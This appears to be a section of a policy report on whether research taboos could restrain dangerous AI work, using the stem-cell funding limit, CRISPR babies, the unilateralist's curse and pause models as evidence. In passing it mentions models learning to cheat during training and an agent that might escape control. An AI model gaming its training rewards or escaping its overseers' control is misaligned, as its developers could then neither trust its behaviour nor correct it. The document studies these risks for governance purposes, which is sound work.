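In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. The method destroyed embryos, so many Americans opposed it. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could support research on existing cell lines, but not the creation or study of new ones. Eligibility depended on when a line was created, so researchers could easily tell which cells they were allowed to use. The sanction was financial, and scientists with private or state money could still create and study new lines where state law allowed it. Unlike a taboo, the policy came from outside the profession, and most stem-cell scientists disliked it.

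To estimate how much stem cell research the United States lost because of the 2001 policy, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared the field with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that the policy did not restrict. They needed this comparison because other countries were catching up in many sciences at the time, so counting American papers before and after 2001 would not have isolated the policy's effect. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998, and scientists considered them about equally important. Their methods were so different that researchers couldn't easily move from one field to the other.

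They took 16 influential papers on human embryonic stem cells, from a list the government had drawn up in June 2001, and 51 on RNA interference. Then they counted the later papers that cited them, separately for American and foreign authors. If S is the ratio of American to foreign citations in stem cells and R is the same ratio in RNA interference, the effect they wanted is roughly

(S after / S before) / (R after / R before).

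If S fell from 1 to 0.54 while R fell from 1 to 0.9, for instance, the result would be 0.6, meaning that American stem-cell research would be 40% below the level expected from the other field. The statistical model makes this comparison for each year, and also adjusts for the age of each cited paper and for some papers attracting more citations than others.

| Period | American follow-on research, relative to the rest of the world and to RNA interference |
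|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

Overall, American output was an estimated 35% to 40% below the expected level. The gap was widest in 2003, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The August decision cannot explain much of the drop in 2001, because a project takes at least six months to be published. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put applications for stem-cell grants on hold. Scientists may have held back because they expected a restriction, before they knew what it would be.

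The top universities accounted for most of the recovery. Output at the top 25 fell by about a third on average and had almost fully recovered from 2004 on, while output at other American institutions fell by 46% and recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had around $50 million from donors by 2006. Researchers with foreign partners were also less affected, as their joint papers declined only in 2001. State governments promised a lot of money but were slow to pay it out. New Jersey was the first to fund projects, in December 2005, when the recovery was already under way.

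The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the policy increased funding worldwide, because it spurred states, companies and philanthropists to contribute. Furman and colleagues estimate that private money roughly matched public money in the years after the decision. But scientists needed time to find donors, and some of the donated money went on duplication, because a scientist with both public and private funding had to keep two physically separate laboratories, one for each set of cells. The approved cells were also a poor substitute, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them and made them unsuitable for treating patients.

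The 35–40% figure omits some of the harm and may overstate the rest. It compares the United States with other countries, so it would be the same whether American research had disappeared or partly moved to Israel or Britain. Citations measure scientific activity, not treatments. Furman and colleagues could follow only research that built on the papers they chose, so they would have missed a completely new approach.

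The American restrictions may also have harmed research they did not forbid. When Furman and colleagues used adult and animal stem cells as the comparison instead of RNA interference, the American shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a bad comparison because many laboratories worked with several kinds of cell. One explanation for this result is that American research on the permitted cells suffered too. A survey of several hundred American stem-cell scientists, published in 2011, fits this explanation, as it found that years of changing rules had hurt even those who worked with less controversial cells.

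The main lesson of the stem-cell case for AI is that a funding restriction affects some researchers much more than others. Conditions favored the restriction on human embryonic stem cells. Only a handful of laboratories were working on them when the policy began, most academic biologists depended on grants, and their published papers showed which cells they had used. Yet institutions with rich donors had returned to the research within about three years. The leading AI companies don't depend on government grants, and they expect far larger profits than stem cells offered in 2001. If a government refused to fund a kind of AI research, it would mainly stop university groups and hardly affect the companies closest to building the system in question.

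## What makes a research taboo cheap, effective and enforceable

The table lists answers to the four questions for each proposal and case. Its last column records only what people did, and some of those who abstained would have done so without any norm.

| Case | What is off-limits | Who penalises a breach | What abstaining costs | Did people abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with physical action spaces | Training on reward for systems that move things directly | Nobody | Much of the performance on difficult manual work | No |
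| Long-term planning agents | Planners trained with enough resources to become dangerous; no agreed threshold | Nobody | Long-running agents that competitors already offer | No |
| RL that makes language models more capable | Rewards for solving hard problems | Nobody | Much of what makes AI agents worth buying | No, apart from pauses after incidents |
| Grading a model's written reasoning | Rewards that depend on the chain of thought | Public critics | A little performance | Mostly, with accidental breaches |
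| Reasoning in hidden states | No agreed line | Public critics | Disputed | Apparently not |
| Autonomous weapons at KAIST | Weapons without "meaningful human control", undefined | Foreign researchers, by boycott | Perhaps nothing | KAIST promised to; nobody monitored it |
| Predicting crime from faces | Software that labels people criminals from a photograph | A publisher, a university and critics | Almost nothing | Partly; related work continued |
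| Solar geoengineering before 2006 | Almost any study of it, by an unwritten norm | Colleagues | Knowledge of a cheap way to cool the planet | Mostly |
| Pregnancies with edited embryos | Starting the pregnancy | Colleagues, employers and courts | Little for most families | Yes, with one team known to have breached it |
| Mirror bacteria | Making one, or a complete mirror genome or protein set | Funders and colleagues | Very little | Too early to tell |
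| Embryonic stem cells in the US | Federal money for new cell lines | The government, by withholding grants | Research 35–40% below the expected level | Many did; rich institutions soon returned |

How much people had to give up best distinguishes the taboos that held from those that didn't. People mostly abstained when they had a substitute or when nobody was waiting to buy the result, and carried on when a company would have lost a product. Disapproval alone did not keep people away from something they could sell at a large profit in any of these cases. The stem-cell limit comes closest to a restriction that worked even though people had to give up a lot, and it relied on withholding money rather than on disapproval.

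A sharp boundary seems to matter less, although it helps people who already want to comply. Robotics companies know when they are training on reward and do it openly, while climate scientists avoided a subject whose limits nobody had written down.

Eleven cases can't settle the question, though. A line of work tends to become more profitable as it matures, so the norms that held may have held because they were cheap or because they came early. The table probably also leaves out the most complete taboos, since nobody argues about them.

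Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks people exaggerate how strongly economic forces drive a technology forward. She lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics appear to have slowed. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Small obstacles can also delay a technology when nobody is trying to slow it down. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, includes human cloning and advanced bioweapons among the technologies humanity has declined to pursue.

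These examples show that a valuable technology can be delayed for decades. They are weaker evidence that taboos work, because in many of them a regulator could refuse permission. Grace also points out that people avoid Victorian dress in the street simply because it is "not done", even though nobody forbids it, but hardly anyone would gain much by wearing it.

### What a research community can withhold

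A taboo can hinder a project by making people unwilling to work on it. A professor who proposes a forbidden project has to find doctoral students who are willing to have it on their records. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so a company would notice a few hundred refusals. However, it can offer higher pay to make up for the disapproval. The leading companies are also trying to automate much of their research, and they won't need willing researchers for the parts that AI systems take over.

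People can refuse forbidden work more easily if they have another job to go to. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes that research communities commit to protecting colleagues who turn down military funding. These communities could make the same commitment to engineers who refuse to build a forbidden system, and offer them temporary posts.

How well a taboo works also depends on who funds the research. Refusing grants works on university groups but has little effect on companies with paying customers. Investors might avoid a stigmatised industry for fear of regulation or bad publicity, but gambling and pornography make large profits despite the stigma.

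University groups often share a computing cluster, and whoever runs it can refuse a job. If a company has its own data centre, only chip suppliers and governments can restrict its computing, and they aren't part of the research community. Even a university group may need very little computing power. Scher cites a study of the algorithms behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier will eventually need far more chips, which are easier to detect.

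Ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in research, so an experiment on software may never come before one. Companies usually don't answer to an outside board unless a law requires it. Scher suggests that researchers could register their plans with inspectors, who would screen them before work begins. This would mainly prevent accidental breaches, but a group that hid its real plans couldn't claim that it hadn't understood the rules.

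Journals can enforce a taboo by refusing to publish the research, though this may not deter a company that sells products. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) describes how journals handled He Jiankui's manuscript on the gene-edited twins. *Nature* cancelled its review after his university disowned the work. *JAMA*, a medical journal, asked 11 experts to review it, about three times the usual number, and reportedly rejected it.

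Refusing to publish a paper also hides its evidence. MIT Technology Review polled a dozen experts on the manuscript, and all of them opposed publishing it in a scholarly journal but wanted to read it. Grace describes an arrangement that the physicist Leo Szilárd and others used in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. A journal checked each result and announced that it existed but withheld the details, so that the researchers could still claim credit later. This arrangement suits dangerous findings from permitted work, but it would undermine a ban on the work itself, because the credit would reward researchers for breaking the ban.

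Researchers can refuse to collaborate with an institution, as they did with KAIST, but this hurts a company less because it can buy most of what it needs. Universities can also refuse to hire someone who has built a forbidden system. In industry, experience with a forbidden method helps people get hired as long as rival companies use it, so refusing to hire them would work there only if most companies adopted the taboo at about the same time.

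The last means of enforcing a taboo is reputation, which affects anyone who cares what other researchers think. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that professional codes of conduct typically have no enforcement mechanism. A university group could survive a bad reputation but not the loss of its students, grants or computing time. For a company that neither publishes nor needs grants, the main risk is that people it wants to hire may refuse to join.

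### How a breach becomes known

He Jiankui's experiment came to light because he wanted a paper in *Nature*. The journal requires authors to register clinical trials, so on 8 November 2018 he posted a description of his trial in a public Chinese registry. Quartz's *The Crispr baby news was carefully orchestrated PR* reports that the journalist Antonio Regalado, who had heard rumours on a trip to China, found the documents by searching the web for He's name and the gene he had edited. A company that doesn't want to publish has no reason to create such a public record.

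People who knew about the experiment could have exposed it much earlier. According to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019), He's publicist later counted about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, told He that the experiment put the child's health at risk and said he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at MIT, told He early on that the idea was nuts, and He told him nothing more. Private disapproval didn't stop the experiment, and it left the critics knowing less about it.

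William Hurlbut, a bioethicist who had tried to talk He Jiankui out of creating gene-edited babies, said afterwards that people hadn't been sure what to do. A community that wants insiders to speak up has to tell them whom to contact and protect them when they do.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find secret AI projects. He suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Researchers who enforce a taboo collect no penalties, so they would need a donor to fund similar rewards.

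For companies that inspectors already know about, Scher proposes having five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. AI tools could also search the company's code for violations. The signatures would be cheap to collect, though a highly competent cheat could evade this check. Both methods need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it, and Scher warns that governments could misuse such monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

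### Twenty groups and one breach

A taboo can persuade nearly everyone and still fail. If each of N capable groups abstains with probability a, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − aᴺ.

If each group has a 95% chance of abstaining, the chance of at least one breach is 23% with five groups and 64% with 20. Each of the 20 groups would need a 99.7% chance of abstaining to bring the risk down to 5%. The risk also grows over time. If each group has a 95% chance of abstaining for one year, five groups have a 64% chance of at least one breach within four years.

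The group that goes ahead may have good motives. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider people who all want to serve the common good and can each act alone. Whoever most overestimates the benefits of acting decides for everybody. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859, expecting little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

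Bostrom and colleagues use the same formula, with 1 − a as the chance that a group mistakes a harmful project for a good one. If a project's true value is −1 and each group's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, a single group has a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one group does is about 50% with four groups and 97% with 20.

One remedy is for each group to set a higher threshold for acting on its own estimate. A group that likes a project nobody else has tried should suspect that it has overestimated the project's value. The 2016 version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assumes that the true values of projects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy is then for each group to act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two groups, or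 1 when there are four.

Groups can also follow a shared rule or a majority vote that they still disagree with. A taboo is such a rule, since a group may think the forbidden work is harmless and still not do it. American microbiologists accepted a rule like this in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until scientists could agree on guidelines at a conference the following February.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that a general principle of conformity would slow progress, which loyalty, punishment and lack of funding already hold back. It cites people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that mavericks seem to have done good quite often, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have offset too much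 deference in the past.

The objection is a good argument against deferring to the majority about everything, but a weaker one against a taboo on one kind of system, as long as the taboo's advocates can describe the harm they expect. The essay itself recommends arguing from specific harms.

The curse can also produce bad taboos. It applies whenever any member of a group can block a project, because the most pessimistic member then decides whether it goes ahead. If any of several eminent scientists can make a subject disreputable, one of them may eventually do so by mistake.

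### When the groups watch one another

Groups that watch one another don't decide independently. Suppose each of 20 groups has a 5% chance of breaching a taboo. In the extreme case where they copy each other perfectly, there is only a 5% chance of any breach, but if one group breaches the taboo, they all do. The expected number of breaches is one, the same as if they decided separately. Copying is therefore much safer if a single breach can cause a catastrophe, but makes no difference on average if the harm is proportional to the number of breaches.

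A laboratory has less reason to fear falling behind if it can see that its rivals are abstaining, and more if it suspects one of cheating, even wrongly. Letting other groups check therefore has some value. But people who see others keeping quiet about a violation can also become less likely to report it. If each of the 60 or so people who knew about He Jiankui's experiment had had an independent 5% chance of going public, the chance that at least one would have done so was about 95%. Perhaps they stayed silent because others did, or perhaps He chose people who would keep quiet.

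Two recent mathematical models estimate how much one group achieves by holding back alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), every lab initially puts 50% of its effort into research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops, its rivals also cut their research effort, but only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the labs would achieve if they all followed the same rule.

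*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries, one ahead of the other. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%, and the same pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%. After 12 months, however, the other country would overtake a leader that paused alone. A pause by both can continue, and at 24 months it lowers the probability to 7%.

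This last figure assumes that the danger ends for everyone once the first country has got through it safely. If the second country still has to go through the same dangerous period, a 24-month pause leaves the probability at 79%. The percentages are not much use as forecasts because they are so sensitive to this one assumption. The comparison does suggest that a group abstaining on its own achieves more if it has a comfortable lead, and only until that lead runs out.

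### When a taboo pays

A taboo is worth having if

fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the taboo.

In a hypothetical example, at least one of 20 groups is certain to build a system if there is no taboo, and building it carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs $10 trillion. A taboo reduces the chance that anyone builds it to 64%. This lowers the probability of the accident from 1% to 0.64%, which prevents $36 billion of expected harm. If people forgo $20 billion of benefits even after turning to substitutes, and lose another $5 billion through discouraged research and enforcement, the taboo costs $25 billion, less than the harm it prevents. If only five groups were capable of building the system, the taboo would prevent $77 billion of expected harm.

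Displacement can reverse this result, because a group that breaks the taboo may work in secret, without outside reviewers or the best engineers. If this raises the chance of an accident from 1% to 1.5%, the overall probability of an accident is 64% × 1.5%, or 0.96%, and the taboo's benefit shrinks to $4 billion. The taboo costs more than it saves once secrecy raises the chance of an accident above about 1.2%.

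A restriction that people can evade probably still stops part of the work, because a group that moves abroad or underground loses staff, suppliers and time. People do plan around restrictions, though. Science reports that in 2017 He Jiankui asked an American consultant about finding investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company based in China or in Thailand, where the rules might have been looser. Grace repeats a similar worry about AI, that restraint would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, and reckless developers elsewhere would build the technology first. But Grace also complains that people tend to treat any economic incentive as infinitely strong and any rule that somebody can evade as worthless.

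A taboo also stops people from studying how the forbidden systems fail. Anthropic's experiment with flawed training tasks, for instance, would have broken a strict ban on training language models with reward. Anyone who later builds a forbidden system anyway will know less about making it safe, which raises the chance of an accident. *Agreements Have a Clock* avoids this problem by assuming that both countries continue safety research during a pause.

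A taboo that exempts safety research could still let researchers build capable models, because a training run that shows how a capable model learns to cheat also produces one. Limiting the exemption to small systems would make it harder to abuse, but results from those systems may not apply to large ones.

If a taboo is meant to prevent human extinction, almost any reduction in the probability of extinction justifies almost any cost. The question is then whether the taboo reduces that probability at all.

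### Who leaves the field

Supporters of a ban on developing AI more capable than people argue that it would slow the work even if anyone could evade it. Most researchers want to publish their findings and have their society think well of their work. If Anyone Builds It guesses that if publishing better AI algorithms were illegal, "perhaps 99.9 percent" of people would obey, along with almost every company. Scher informally guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level.

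Out of 30,000 researchers, the lower guess of 0.1% is 30 people, who might achieve little without funding or large computers, while the higher guess of 10% is 3,000, enough to staff several companies. Both guesses are for a law backed by public disapproval, and a taboo alone would presumably deter fewer people.

The opposing argument is that stigma drives out conscientious researchers and leaves the field to the others. How much this matters depends on how many leave. If 90% of researchers left, the remaining 10% would each have to be ten times as dangerous to pose the same total danger, which seems unlikely. But in a rich industry perhaps only 5% would leave, including many of the people who might have objected to a reckless project. Those who stayed would then need to be only about 5% more dangerous per person to cancel out the benefit, and companies could soon fill the empty posts.

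A strong stigma probably helps, but a weak one could make matters worse. A stigma weaker than the one attached to incest may be enough to hold back a kind of AI system that nobody sells yet, since its few researchers could switch to something else without giving up much. Some sceptics think nothing weaker would hold back AI.

### Should the ban cover algorithms?

The broadest proposal is to stop all research on better AI algorithms. Its supporters argue that nobody can withdraw a discovery once it is public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 4 × 10²² in five years, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop working. A single idea can also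 save years at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required about sevenfold. If training comes to need so little computation that ordinary computers can do it, governments would have to monitor those computers too or abandon the limit.

Opponents reply that nobody can say which research is dangerous. A more efficient algorithm makes it cheaper to train both a program that reads hospital scans and an agent that might escape control. Scher leaves open what a ban should cover and admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. The draft agreement aims for narrow restrictions, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, but says they might have to be somewhat broad within AI.

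*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests banning specific lines of algorithm research and having developers write rules that forbid their own models from speeding up AI research. A ban on specific lines is easier to follow than a general ban, but someone has to identify each line in advance, and the list won't include a breakthrough that nobody expected.

Both sides may be right. Wrongly allowing a discovery is a permanent mistake if discoveries can't be undone, but a ban will often stop harmless work if nobody can predict their effects. Researchers under a taboo would have to guess which ideas were too dangerous to test, and the tests may need only eight chips.

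A norm against publishing more efficient algorithms would be easier to enforce, because everyone can see who publishes. It would also directly address the worry that nobody can take a discovery back. But most of the burden would fall on academics, who need publications, while the leading companies could keep using what they discovered.
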